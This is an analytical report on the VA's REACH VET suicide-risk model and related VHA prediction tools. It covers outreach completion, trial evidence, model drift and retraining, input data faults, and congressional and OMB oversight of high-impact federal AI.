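Clinicians reached almost twice as many flagged patients in December 2018 (4,020 of 6,624) as in March 2017 (2,024 of 6,334), according to McCarthy and colleagues. The success rate of outreach fell from 74% to 71% over that period, but clinicians were trying to contact twice as many people, probably including many who were harder to find.

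VHA staff have also written that providers contacted 98% of the 6,579 veterans flagged in October 2020. That figure measures attempted outreach, so an unanswered call would count. If the success rate that month was between the 71% of December 2018 and the 89% of September 2021, clinicians reached between 70% and 87% of the list, which would leave at least 800 veterans, and perhaps 2,000, unreached. Almost half of the veterans flagged that month had been homeless at some point in the previous two years, which may help explain why many were hard to reach by phone.

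Repeat flags cause a further problem with the figures. GAO counted 351,234 flags for 98,814 veterans between February 2017 and June 2021, so about 72% of the flags were for someone the model had already flagged. It flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. After a repeat flag, the clinician decides whether to contact the veteran again and does not have to write anything unless the veteran's care should change.

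A 99% rate of attempted outreach is hard to reconcile with that rule. Either clinicians did far more than VHA required, or the dashboard counts work they did after an earlier flag. The second seems much more likely. If so, the September 2021 figure means that clinicians had tried to contact nearly everyone on the list at some point, not necessarily that month.

Completion would then rise as the programme aged, even if staff became no better at handling new patients. Suppose 72% of the patients on a month's list are repeats who all have an earlier attempt on record, and clinicians try to contact 90% of the new patients. The dashboard would show 97% completion. This effect can't explain all of the improvement since 2017, because fewer than half of the patients had an attempt on record at the start. But VHA would learn more from a separate figure for patients on the list for the first time.

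The recorded changes in care were small compared with the 88% to 99% of patients whose care clinicians had evaluated by the end of 2018 and in 2021. The programme's evaluation found only a modest rise in new safety plans. In GAO's data, 74,888 veterans had no patient record flag before the model identified them, and 5,438 of them, or about 7%, received one afterwards. So clinicians seldom placed these veterans in VHA's own high-risk category. They didn't necessarily think the model was wrong, because the flag is for people who have shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and a patient can have a high statistical risk without either.

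### What raised completion

VHA gave extra help, called *facilitation*, to facilities that were falling behind. The standard rollout consisted of policy memos, a coordinator at each site, online training and written materials, according to *Learning health systems*. Facilitation added continuing advice tailored to the site. An outside team visited, worked out a plan with local staff and supported them remotely for six months.

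*Impact of Implementation Facilitation on the REACH VET Clinical Program* compares the six months before and after facilitation began at 23 facilities that had missed their completion targets. Coordinator acknowledgement, clinician acknowledgement, care evaluations and attempted outreach all improved over time. Facilitation made a clear additional difference only to attempted outreach, which had the most room to improve because it was the task clinicians completed least often nationally. This result needs some caution because the study was a before-and-after comparison of facilities that VHA had picked for their poor results, and some of them would probably have improved without facilitation.

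Pressure from above may have mattered as much. VHA's suicide prevention staff regularly briefed the head of VHA and members of Congress, which led to questions about facilities that lagged. Regional managers received completion figures every month. In April 2017, the share of flagged veterans with an outreach attempt ranged from 0% at some facilities to 100% at others. By October 2020, the lowest share at any facility was 81%. Nobody can separate the effect of this pressure from that of training, templates or growing familiarity, because they all happened at the same time.

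*Local implementation evaluation of a suicide prevention predictive model* (Pont, Stanley and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 218 patients whom REACH VET flagged over 12 months at one large VA health system. Staff completed each required step for at least 94% of them. In the following six months, 88% received outpatient mental health treatment, and 83% took part in safety planning either in that period or around the time of the flag. These rates are high, but the study had no comparison group, and many of these patients would have received the same care without a flag.

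STORM's randomised policy notice was a much better test of one way to get more reviews completed. Under the version with extra oversight, a centre that had reviewed fewer than 97% of its very-high-risk patients after six months would have to write an action plan and accept outside support. The evaluators expected patients at centres that received this version to do better.

*Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) covered 89 of the 140 centres. The median centre had reviewed 71% of its patients. Of the centres that received the threat, 11% met the 97% target, compared with 30% of the others. The median completion rates were closer, at 71% and 78%, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Minegishi and colleagues found a difference in the same direction across all 140 centres.

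The trial rules out a large benefit from the threat fairly well, but it does not establish that threats backfire. The median centre had only 18 patients to review, so one missed review would put it at 94%, below the 97% target. Some regional managers also imposed action plans on all their centres, regardless of which notice each had received, which would have blurred the comparison. If VHA had added the warning everywhere and completion had then risen, as it did under REACH VET, people would probably have credited the warning.

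Rogal and colleagues also asked each centre which of 68 methods it had used to get reviews done. Four were associated with higher completion rates: monitoring progress and adjusting to it, adapting the process to local needs, holding an initial training session, and meeting regularly to share lessons. Testing 68 methods would be expected to produce three or four such results by chance. The evidence was stronger for monitoring and sharing lessons, so those two are more likely to help. Centres that used more methods did not have higher completion rates. Centres that had received more one-to-one training on pain treatment before the notice, usually from a clinical pharmacist, completed about 40% more of their reviews, although the most motivated centres may have been the ones that asked for the training.

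### A mandate that reached fewer than a third

After VHA widened STORM's mandatory reviews to the top 5% of patients, only 29.8% of the newly covered patients had a documented review, even though the rule required one. The rate among controls was 4.2%.

The low figure also affects what the trial can tell VHA about reviews. The researchers compared everyone the mandate covered with everyone it did not, whether or not a review took place. This is the right way to judge the mandate, because VHA can order reviews but can't guarantee them. It is a weak way to judge the reviews themselves. If the mandate works only by causing more reviews, then roughly:

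effect of the mandate = extra share of patients reviewed × effect of a review

The extra share of patients reviewed was 25.6 percentage points (29.8% minus 4.2%). If reviews had prevented a fifth of serious adverse events among the patients who got them, the rate in the whole group would have fallen by only about 5%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 15%, which would have required reviews to prevent nearly 60% of these events. The trial found no detectable effect on adverse events, which is good evidence that the mandate, as medical centres carried it out, did not prevent many of them. The trial does not show whether a review helps the patient who gets one.

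Completion was much higher for the original top 1%, with a median of 71% in the summer of 2018. The two percentages come from different measures, so they are only roughly comparable, but one would expect a drop when the list grows about fivefold. In the median centre, 18 patients would become roughly 90. If four clinicians spent 15 minutes together on each case (an invented figure), the work would rise from 18 staff hours to 90. Many centres streamlined the process because of the extra work. Centres that switched later may have learned from earlier ones, and some may have begun reviewing the wider group early.

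The gap between STORM's 30% and REACH VET's 99% doesn't show that one programme works and the other doesn't. A STORM review needs several kinds of clinician, while one provider can complete a REACH VET review. The STORM figure also counts from when a patient first comes under the mandate, whereas the REACH VET figure probably includes years of earlier work on the same people.

### Who does the work

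GAO's counts imply that the average facility had about 47 names on its REACH VET list each month, 13 of them new. Thirteen chart reviews and calls are not a heavy load when divided among a hospital's clinicians, but the work isn't evenly divided. VHA flags a fixed share of each facility's patients, regardless of how many suicide prevention staff the facility has.

Coordinators who spoke to Government Executive said their experience varied by facility. Some had more supportive supervisors than others, and some had much larger caseloads than their colleagues elsewhere. They said large caseloads and small teams made it harder to engage veterans who did not respond. Each patient counts as one name on the list, though a patient who answers the phone may need one call and one with no stable address may need many. A measure based on attempts gives a busy coordinator little reason to keep trying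 after the first attempt.

### What clinicians and patients think of the flags

Some clinicians were reluctant to take part in REACH VET at first because VHA had no evidence that it worked. VHA responded by recruiting supporters among each facility's leaders and passing on favourable comments from patients. This may have won clinicians over, but it didn't provide the missing evidence, and a later evaluation did not show a fall in deaths.

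A more lasting complaint is that the model gives clinicians information they already have. Officials at all seven facilities that GAO visited said they already knew most of the flagged veterans because those veterans were in care. VHA's unpublished evaluations also found that the model may mostly identify veterans who already receive the highest levels of mental health care. Yet most veterans the model flagged had no earlier patient record flag, and Pont and colleagues found that other methods had identified only 26% of the flagged patients at their site as high-risk.

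These findings are compatible because a clinician can know a patient without recognising that the patient is at high risk of suicide. A psychiatrist may see someone every month and still be surprised to find their name on the REACH VET list. Another may have worried about a patient for a year without placing a formal flag, so the list gives them a task but no new information. Nobody has published a count of how often each happens. VHA could collect these counts with little effort by adding a question to the provider template that asks whether the clinician already considered the patient high-risk before REACH VET identified them.

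One facility official told GAO that REACH VET sometimes flags patients with a new cancer diagnosis because they are suddenly spending a lot of time in hospital. These patients are in regular contact with VHA but not with its mental health services, and the official thought they were the veterans the model could help most. VHA has also proposed a pilot that would combine the risk score with signs that a patient is dropping out of treatment. That approach seems a better use of clinicians' time than repeatedly flagging someone already in weekly therapy, though it would need its own test.

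Outreach could do harm, for example if a veteran hears "high risk of suicide" as a verdict. To learn how patients might react, researchers gave an anonymous questionnaire to patients on the psychiatric ward of a large VA hospital, and 102 of 188 returned it. The patients read three versions of what a clinician might say: VA's standard script, a more statistical version with a statement that the result doesn't apply to most people the model identifies, and a more collaborative version that listed the patient's own risk factors and asked for the patient's ideas. At least 69% rated each version as caring. The collaborative version was the most popular, chosen by 42%, but the preference was not clear-cut.

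When patients imagined hearing their favourite script, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless afterwards, while seven of the 90 who answered that question agreed. That is a small number, but hopelessness is a serious side effect in a group like this. The survey probably understates it, because patients were only imagining the conversation, they were rating the script they liked best, and almost half of those who received the questionnaire never returned it. One respondent warned clinicians to be careful about frightening a veteran "based on a computer program's calculations".

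Patients outside VHA gave broadly similar answers. In *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, 42 of 62 patients reacted positively at first to the idea of predicting suicide risk from health records and insurance claims. Some were ambivalent because they knew such data have gaps.

Many flagged veterans may never learn that a model was involved. VHA's guidance requires clinicians to notify veterans of their raised statistical risk. At one VA facility, clinicians documented that they had considered extra services for all of the more than 300 flagged patients, but only 7% told the patient about the raised risk. They may have feared doing harm, doubted the flag, or thought an ordinary check-in would go better. Patients who aren't told about the prediction can't question it, even if a clinician calls to ask how they are. VA later produced a sample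 script and a training video, so practice may have changed. Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that the calls are unscripted but that clinicians would say something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide".

### Does a human make the decision?

Miller described REACH VET as pairing technology with "the human touch" and said it was meant to support clinicians, not replace them. This is true of treatment, since a flag does not admit anyone to hospital or change a prescription, and a clinician who reviews the chart and finds nothing to add can leave the patient's care unchanged.

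To make that judgement well, a clinician needs to know what the flag means. VHA chose to show clinicians which items in the record contributed to a patient's risk, so they can spot an outdated diagnosis or a factor that no longer applies. But they may not know how high the risk is. The Department of Veterans Affairs overview from 2018 lists the top tier's risk of suicide within a month as 33 times that of VHA patients overall, without giving an absolute rate. A busy clinician could easily take "33 times" to mean that the patient is in immediate danger. With a base rate of about 3 in 100,000, the patient's risk is about one in 1,000. STORM's dashboard shows the predicted risk as a percentage, so its users are in a better position to disagree with the prediction.

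Clinicians can disagree with a REACH VET flag, but VHA learns little when they do. After a repeat flag, they don't have to record a decision to leave care unchanged. VHA therefore can't readily compare patients whose flags clinicians dismissed with those whose flags they acted on to find out whether clinical judgement improves on the model or makes it worse. Nor could VHA tell from a 99% completion rate whether clinicians were weighing each case carefully or approving whatever appeared on the screen. A sensible record of human review would include the reviewer's own estimate of the risk, made before seeing the model's if possible.

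How thoroughly clinicians can review a prediction also depends on how much time they have. A clinician with one new patient to review this month can read two years of notes, but a STORM team probably can't do that for everyone on a list that has just grown fivefold. In the STORM trial, most patients under the wider mandate had no documented review, so there is no evidence that anyone considered the predictions about them.

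Clinicians review only the patients on the list, which consists of those the model ranks above VHA's threshold. Nobody reviews the several million patients below the threshold to check whether the model was wrong about them. About 98% of the patients who die by suicide in a given month are not on that month's list. A clinician could still identify them through routine screening or an ordinary appointment, but REACH VET does not prompt anyone to look at their charts.

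## How models age and are updated

A risk model's weights stay the same until someone replaces them, while patients, care and record-keeping keep changing. *Drift* is the resulting change in the model's performance. A model can be inaccurate without having drifted. REACH VET's 2017 model missed about 98% of suicides when it was new, so the same miss rate years later would not be drift. Two of VHA's models have long enough records to study drift. Researchers measured the CAN score's performance over five years, and VHA kept the same weights in REACH VET for more than eight years.

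### Why performance changes

The patient population changes slowly. Among the veterans whose CAN scores Kolla and colleagues studied, women made up 8.0% in 2016 and 9.6% in 2020. If the model's weights suit women less well than men, its average performance falls a little each year as the share of women grows. The outcome can also become rarer overall. Positive predictive value is risk concentration times the outcome rate, so it then falls even if the model ranks patients as well as before.

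The way patients receive care can change much faster. CAN's inputs include the number of recent office visits and the latest blood test results, with a separate category for patients who have no result. A veteran who replaced a clinic visit with a phone call in 2020, or skipped a blood test, could get a different score even if their health had not changed.

Record-keeping can change even when patients and their care do not. In October 2015, American hospitals moved to a new set of diagnosis codes, ICD-10. The first suicide model used data from 2009 to 2011, so its diagnosis variables had to be translated into the new codes before VHA could run it on current patients. A poor translation would make it look as if the number of patients with an illness had suddenly changed.

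The programme's own success is the hardest cause to recognise. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 100,000 patients. Without extra help, 100 patients would die, including 20 who were flagged. The programme then prevents half of those 20 deaths.

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths among the 1,000 flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Deaths among the rest | 80 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 2% | 1% |
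| Sensitivity | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |

The model ranks patients as well as before and ten people are alive because of it, but both measures have dropped by about half. An auditor who mistook this drop for drift might switch the model off. Refitting the model could also do harm, because the new weights would reflect the 1% death rate of patients receiving extra care, who would die at a rate of 2% without it. Some of those patients would fall below the threshold, lose the extra care and return to their earlier risk.

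VHA can help distinguish prevention from drift by following patients just below the threshold, who get no flag. If their death rate holds steady while the flagged group's rate falls, prevention becomes a more likely explanation than drift. Data on suicide attempts can produce the opposite error. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that attempts are recorded more fully among flagged patients, which would make the model look better than it is.

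### The CAN score from 2016 to 2021

Kolla and colleagues studied version 2.5 of the CAN model, which predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its developers fitted it to 2016 records, and VHA put it into use in January 2019, when those records were at least two years old. The researchers applied the original weights to everyone in VHA primary care at the end of each year from 2016 to 2020, about 5.5 million veterans a year, and checked who had been admitted or had died by the following March. Their main risk threshold was the 90th percentile.

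Positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. That is a drop of 4 percentage points, which the abstract reports as "4.00%", and a relative fall of 22%. Of every 1,000 flagged veterans, 143 were admitted or died, down from 183.

The yearly figures are more informative than the total. In this table, sensitivity and risk concentration come from the published rates.

| Year of score | Admitted or died within 90 days | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Risk concentration |
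| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3.76% | 18.3% | 48% | 4.9 |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 18.7% | 48% | 4.8 |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 18.4% | 47% | 4.7 |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 15.7% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 14.3% | 48% | 4.8 |

Risk concentration and sensitivity hardly changed. If risk concentration had stayed at exactly 4.9, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 14.5%. Almost all of the decline therefore came from having fewer admissions and deaths to predict. The model identified the riskiest tenth of veterans about as well in 2020 as in 2016. Kolla and colleagues also found that the area under the curve was stable.

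The researchers propose two causes for the drift, the lower outcome rate and shifts in the model's inputs. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth, hospital stays and several blood tests and vital signs, and most of these shifts came in the last year. But refitting the model without these inputs didn't reduce the drift. One would expect this if the lower outcome rate caused most of the drift, since removing inputs doesn't change the number of admissions.

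Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the COVID-19 pandemic, which fits the changes in the inputs better than the changes in the outcomes. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and a 1.4-point fall in positive predictive value between 2019 and 2020. Neither comparison includes the largest drop, 2.7 points, which came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The outcomes for the 2019 scores ran to the end of March 2020, so the pandemic overlapped with only about the last two weeks. Even a complete halt to admissions and deaths for two weeks would have cut a 90-day rate by about a sixth, and the rate fell by a fifth, so something else must have contributed. A change in where veterans went for hospital care, or in which admissions reached VHA's database, would fit the timing, but the published figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

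The drift also added 18,288 false positives, according to the study. This figure is the rise in the false positive rate among veterans without the outcome (from 8.5% to 8.8%) multiplied by the number of those veterans in the final year. It is an increase of about 4% over the roughly 450,000 false positives already on the list.

Calibration clearly worsened. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the observed rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so by 2020 predicted risk was about a quarter too high. The mismatch was greatest among the veterans with the highest predicted risks. A clinician who looked only at percentiles would not have noticed the mismatch.

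Some VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who get a palliative care visit, counting a CAN score of 90 or more as high-risk. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Among those who got a visit, however, the share who survived 90 days without being admitted rose from 61% to 69%. Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, argues in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that a stable figure like this could mislead policymakers because the patients behind it have changed. He would pause such measures during a disruption instead of using them to decide funding.

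He is right about the measure, but "false positive" is a harsh name for some of these patients. Good palliative care can keep people out of hospital, and when a veteran stays at home because of it, the model's prediction counts as a mistake. As Parikh himself says, palliative care also helps people who are not close to death.

The study reports results by period and by threshold, and drift was smaller at the highest thresholds. It does not report results by race or sex, so performance could have declined in a smaller group even though the average stayed stable.

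### Eight years with one set of suicide weights

VHA used the 61-variable model to rank patients until replacing it in June 2025. According to McCarthy's slides, the model's weights were based on records from 2009 to 2011, which were about 14 to 16 years old by then.

It is hard to tell whether the old model drifted, because the 2018 estimate of its risk concentration is too imprecise to compare with the original. Staff could not detect drift from the list either, because its length is fixed.

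According to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, VHA's researchers developed REACH VET 2.0 using data on more than 7 million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. Its 650 variables cover patients' clinical histories, their demographics and the areas where they live, and the model uses updated values as a patient's circumstances change. The new model is an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several models, whereas the old one was a single regression. If one model in the ensemble ranks a patient too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel.

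The paper reports that REACH VET 2.0 identifies more cases and concentrates risk more strongly. Even if the new model doubled the 2018 risk concentration, from 19 to 38, its sensitivity would rise only from 1.9% to 3.8% and its positive predictive value from 0.054% to about 0.11%. The monthly list would then include about seven of the 179 patients who die by suicide, up from three or four, without adding reviews.

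REACH VET 2.0 also launched with old training data, the most recent about five and a half years old and the oldest more than nine. All of the data came from before the pandemic, when few office visits usually meant little contact with VHA. By 2025, a veteran with few office visits might have been seeing a psychiatrist by video every week. The CAN study found large shifts in this kind of input, so the model's accuracy on 2016–2019 patients is weak evidence of its accuracy now.

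Most of the training period also came after the programme's launch. If clinicians had prevented many suicides among flagged patients, the new weights would underestimate the risk for similar patients, as in the example of 1,000 flags. The evaluations found no fall in deaths, so this distortion is probably small.

Part of the delay is unavoidable because VHA depends on death certificate data. A study published in July 2025 could use outcomes only up to 2021. VA also wanted time to test the new model for performance and bias, and in October 2024 it planned to launch the model in early 2025 (Government Executive, 2024). Evan Carey, acting director of VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, later told lawmakers that the update was meant to ensure "ongoing high performance" in finding veterans in the "highest risk quartiles" (Government Executive, 2025). But a quartile is a quarter of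 all patients, and REACH VET flags one in 1,000, so a model can sort patients into quartiles well and still flag the wrong people.

### Refitting for veterans in the legal system

Updating can also mean fitting a model to one group. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested this on veterans with recent contact with courts, jails or prisons. It used data from five months of 2021, with nearly 7 million patients in each. About 42,500 of these patients had such contact, and on average 176 of them attempted or died by suicide within 30 days.

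For each month, the researchers fitted one model to all patients and a second to legally involved patients alone. Both models predicted attempts and deaths together. The model for all patients put an average of 672 legally involved veterans in its top 0.1%, so the researchers flagged the same number with the second model to keep the workload equal.

| | Positive predictive value | False negative rate |
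| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fitted to all patients | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Model fitted to legally involved patients | 12.4% | 52.7% |
| The same, with four added predictors | 12.1% | 53.6% |

An extra 0.7 percentage points among 672 people is about five more correctly flagged patients a month. Prediction improved for attempts but not for deaths. Refitting did better than adding predictors, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

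The gain may be smaller still in practice, because the researchers tested each model on the same data they had fitted it to. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because they treated every model the same way, but it overstates the separate model's performance more. That model estimated more than 50 weights from about 176 outcomes, while the general model had about 2,710, and a model with so few outcomes per weight fits chance patterns much more closely. Small differences in these figures also don't mean much. Adding predictors cannot worsen a regression's overall fit to its own data, yet the positive predictive value fell by 0.3 points when the researchers added them.

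The experiment also does not show what VHA lost by keeping its 2017 weights, because both models were newly fitted. Measuring that loss would require comparing the old and new weights on the same later patients.

### When the records change

The same researchers found a fault in the March 2021 data. Four variables were zero for every patient: days of inpatient mental health care in the past seven months, and mental health discharges in the past one, six and twelve months. This can't be true of nearly 7 million people. The number of days with any care was also perfectly correlated with the number of days with outpatient care, as would happen if hospital stays were missing from the data. The researchers dropped five variables and continued.

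The fault turned up in data for a research project and may never have affected the monthly lists. In a model in use it would be serious, because the formula treats a missing record of a hospital stay as no stay. Patients just out of psychiatric hospital, who have one of the highest suicide rates in VHA, would drop down the ranking. Other patients would take their places, and no error message would appear. This can happen in many more places in a model with 650 variables than in one with 61, so the larger model needs automatic checks for inputs that suddenly drop to zero or shift from their usual range.

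Records already differ between sites within VHA. Cox, Grijalva and colleagues, in *Challenges in model transportability between VHA sites*, tested whether a model loses accuracy when moved from one VHA site to another. They used data on patients from 2015 to 2019 to predict each patient's yearly number of non-emergency outpatient visits. Differences in the sites' data made the model less transferable. The outcome has little to do with suicide, but the model used the usual inputs: diagnoses, medications, laboratory results, vital signs and emergency visits.

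There is little direct evidence on how VA's move to a new commercial record system affects its risk models. If differences between existing VHA sites are enough to weaken a model, a new system with its own codes and forms could well weaken it more. The rollout is also gradual, so a national model will have to draw on both systems for years.

REACH VET is partly protected because each facility has its own cutoff. If a new system lowered every score at one hospital by the same proportion, the hospital's list would not change. CAN percentiles rank veterans across VHA, so the same shift would lower that hospital's patients in the national ranking, and they could lose places in programmes for high-risk patients. Local cutoffs don't help when information is missing for only some patients, as with the hospital stays.

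### How often to update

*Recalibration* adjusts the predicted risks without changing the model's weights. *Retraining* estimates new weights from newer data. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the growth of telehealth. They add that recalibration may not suit CAN, because CAN scores are percentiles and recalibration usually keeps patients in the same order. The same is true of REACH VET's list. Recalibration would matter much more for STORM, because correcting its percentages would change what clinicians read and, with a fixed risk threshold like the one in the trial, which patients they had to review.

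How often VHA can usefully retrain a model depends on the outcome it predicts. At CAN's 2020 rate, about 160,000 veterans are admitted or die within 90 days, and VHA learns of most of these events soon afterwards, so it could refit that model every year. At the 2018 rate, there are only about 2,100 suicides a year, and the data arrive late. Refitting the suicide model monthly would mostly capture chance variation, and an automatic refit on data like those from March 2021 would have dropped recent psychiatric admissions as a predictor. Refitting it every two or three years on several years of data seems more sensible, while waiting eight years is hard to defend.

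Stable weights let a facility compare this year's scores with last year's. McCarthy and colleagues could evaluate REACH VET because they applied one model to patients from before and after the program's launch. Each update also changes who is on the list, and VHA has to repeat its accuracy and fairness checks. But if VHA stores each month's inputs and scores, it can run a new model on old patients and keep most of the comparability. It apparently did not do this in 2018, because Harris and colleagues had to reconstruct that year's scores.

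Parikh wants health systems to decide in advance when they will recalibrate or suspend a model, because they too often correct models only after a retrospective study. For CAN, that study appeared in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes it measured. VHA could have seen most of the problem much earlier by comparing predicted with observed rates every quarter. When it changes models, it could also run the old and new versions side by side for a few months and publish how many patients appear on both lists. Without that figure, a facility whose list looked different in July 2025 could not tell whether its patients had changed or only the model had.

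## Oversight of risk models and of clinical chatbots

A clinician who reviews a REACH VET flag decides about one veteran. Even a clinician who finds half the flags useless cannot change the model's weights, move the threshold or switch the model off. *Oversight* is the power to do those things and to find out how well the tool performs. Both powers are necessary. Reporters found a fault in REACH VET but could not fix it, and an official who never sees a tool's error rate has no reason to stop it.

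VA usually responds to concerns about AI by describing only the clinician's role. After VA's watchdog issued a warning in January 2026, a spokesman told Nextgov/FCW that "VA clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. Even if that is true for every patient, VA may still not know how often the tool is wrong.

### Who could check the risk models

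| | What they could learn | What they could do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VHA's suicide prevention office | Every score, flag, completed task and recorded death | Change or stop the model |
| GAO | Whatever VHA's records and staff showed its auditors | Recommend |
| Congress | What VA, GAO and witnesses told it | Pass laws, set funding |
| Reporters | Public documents and interviews | Publish |

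VHA's Office of Mental Health and Suicide Prevention had by far the most power over REACH VET. According to GAO, the office monitors how facilities carry out suicide prevention policy, evaluates the results, and oversees the data systems that identify veterans at statistical risk. It therefore both ran the programme and was its main evaluator. The office published some unwelcome results, including the finding that deaths did not fall, but kept other evaluations internal. Outsiders know what those found only because officials told GAO. Harris and colleagues calculated the first published positive predictive value in 2025, eight years after the launch.

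A 2019 bill on veterans' mental health, which became law the following year, required GAO to review REACH VET. Its auditors spent 17 months on the work and produced the best public figures on repeat flags. But GAO summarised VHA's own studies on whether the model was accurate and whether the programme helped. It made no recommendations to VA.

In 2022, GAO also published all 61 of the model's variables in an appendix, nearly two years before The Fuller Project reported what was missing from them. Anyone could have checked the list then to see how the model treated women. But Congress had asked GAO how VA manages veterans at high risk, not whether the model works equally well for men and women.

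The journalists asked the right question but couldn't get the data to answer it. *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, a Fuller Project investigation published by The Markup, reports that VA keeps a monthly dashboard of flagged patients and their outcomes. A spokesperson said VA would share that information only in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Patient confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names, and perhaps counts from a facility with 16 people on its list, but a poor reason to withhold national totals by sex and race. Clinicians had been acting on the model's output for seven years when Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, told the reporters he wasn't sure what VA was doing to comply with two presidential orders on bias in federal AI. The press office said Miller's office was working on "the development of compliance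 reviews and monitors".

### What Congress did with its power

Jon Tester, who chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, responded quickly to the investigation with a 2024 bill that would have given VA 60 days from enactment to add military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence to its suicide prevention model, REACH VET (The Markup, *Bill Would Force V.A. to Overhaul Suicide Prevention Algorithm*). VA replied that it was already planning an update and was considering those factors along with others, such as pregnancy and endometriosis. REACH VET 2.0, launched in June 2025, included both of the factors in Tester's bill. It is unclear how much the bill influenced their inclusion, since VA had described its update as independent.

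Naming variables in a law is a clumsy way to fix a statistical model. VA could add military sexual trauma to the list of candidate variables, and the fitting procedure could give it a weight of nearly zero, which would satisfy the law without changing any veteran's risk ranking. Sixty days is also too short to refit a suicide model and test it properly. A requirement to publish the false negative rate and calibration separately for women and men every year would have been harder to satisfy in name only, and it would have left the choice of variables to the people with the data.

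At a House subcommittee hearing on VA's use of AI in September 2025, the subcommittee's chairman, Tom Barrett, called REACH VET's results promising (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, transcript of *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Charles Worthington, then VA's chief AI officer, said the programme was "improving outpatient care and reducing suicide attempts". This fairly summarises the evaluations' favourable findings, but his opening statement did not mention deaths.

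Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, was not convinced that VA was ready to deploy AI. She pointed to weak governance, a plan to cut at least 20% of VA's technology workforce and the lack of a confirmed chief information officer. She also asked how veterans find out about AI they never deal with directly. Worthington answered that VA relies on its published strategy and its inventory of AI uses. If a clinician doesn't mention the model to a veteran on the REACH VET list, the veteran would have to find one entry among several hundred on a government website to learn about it.

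The funding law that followed provided $698 million for suicide prevention and encouraged VA to use predictive modelling, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. Such encouragement gives VA political cover but gives Congress no new information. Congress can learn more by ordering evaluations, as it did with the GAO review. It could order a randomised comparison of REACH VET with another use of the same staff time.

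### The federal rules

An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress wrote that requirement into law two years later. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10, which required safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025 OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the rights and safety categories into one, *high-impact AI*.

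The new memo kept much of the old one's substance, although its title suggests a sharp change. Worthington told colleagues the next day that it "retains many of the same requirements as the old memo (but slimmed down)", in an email that the ACLU (2025) published.

Under M-25-21, an AI use is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or human health and safety. M-25-21 also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact if they are a principal basis for a decision. In health care, these include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

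A VHA tool's use can be high-impact even if clinicians always make the decision. Simple systems, such as the 2017 REACH VET regression, are covered if they learned from data. A rule that staff should call every patient who has just left a psychiatric hospital is not covered, because people wrote it, although it might direct just as much care.

For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

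- test the tool before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use
- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and have a named official sign to accept the risk
- monitor performance, including changes in the data or in how staff use the tool
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
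- take feedback from users and the public

Some of these suit REACH VET well. Monitoring for changes in the data would catch a month in which every patient's hospital stays were recorded as zero, as happened in the research data for March 2021. Replacing 61 variables with 650 would surely count as a "significant modification", which calls for a new assessment. The right to appeal is a poor fit. It makes sense when an algorithm denies a veteran a benefit, but REACH VET's worst possible error is ranking someone too low, and that person has no decision to appeal and no way of knowing about the ranking. Only the agency can find those errors, by counting deaths among the people it did not flag.

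Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards, and after that they had to stop using any high-impact tool that lacked them. Each agency enforces this rule on itself. Its chief AI officer, who is supposed to promote AI, also can decide whether a use is high-impact, exempt a small pilot, or waive a safeguard that would seriously impede the agency's work. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment also works for the agency. OMB receives a report of each waiver and can ask to see the reasoning behind a classification. Patients can't enforce any of these requirements because the memo creates no rights for the public.

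In March 2026, only weeks before the deadline, VA's chief AI officer, Worthington, announced that he was leaving, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure* (2026).

### What VA's inventory shows

VA classes 215 uses, or 59% of its 2025 inventory, as high-impact, compared with 64% in 2024. VA is unusually willing to apply the label. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register built from OMB's data, lists 445 high-impact uses across the government, so VA has nearly half. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported 447 uses and classed two as high-impact. VA runs hospitals and HHS mostly doesn't, but a gap this wide probably also reflects how strictly each agency interprets "principal basis".

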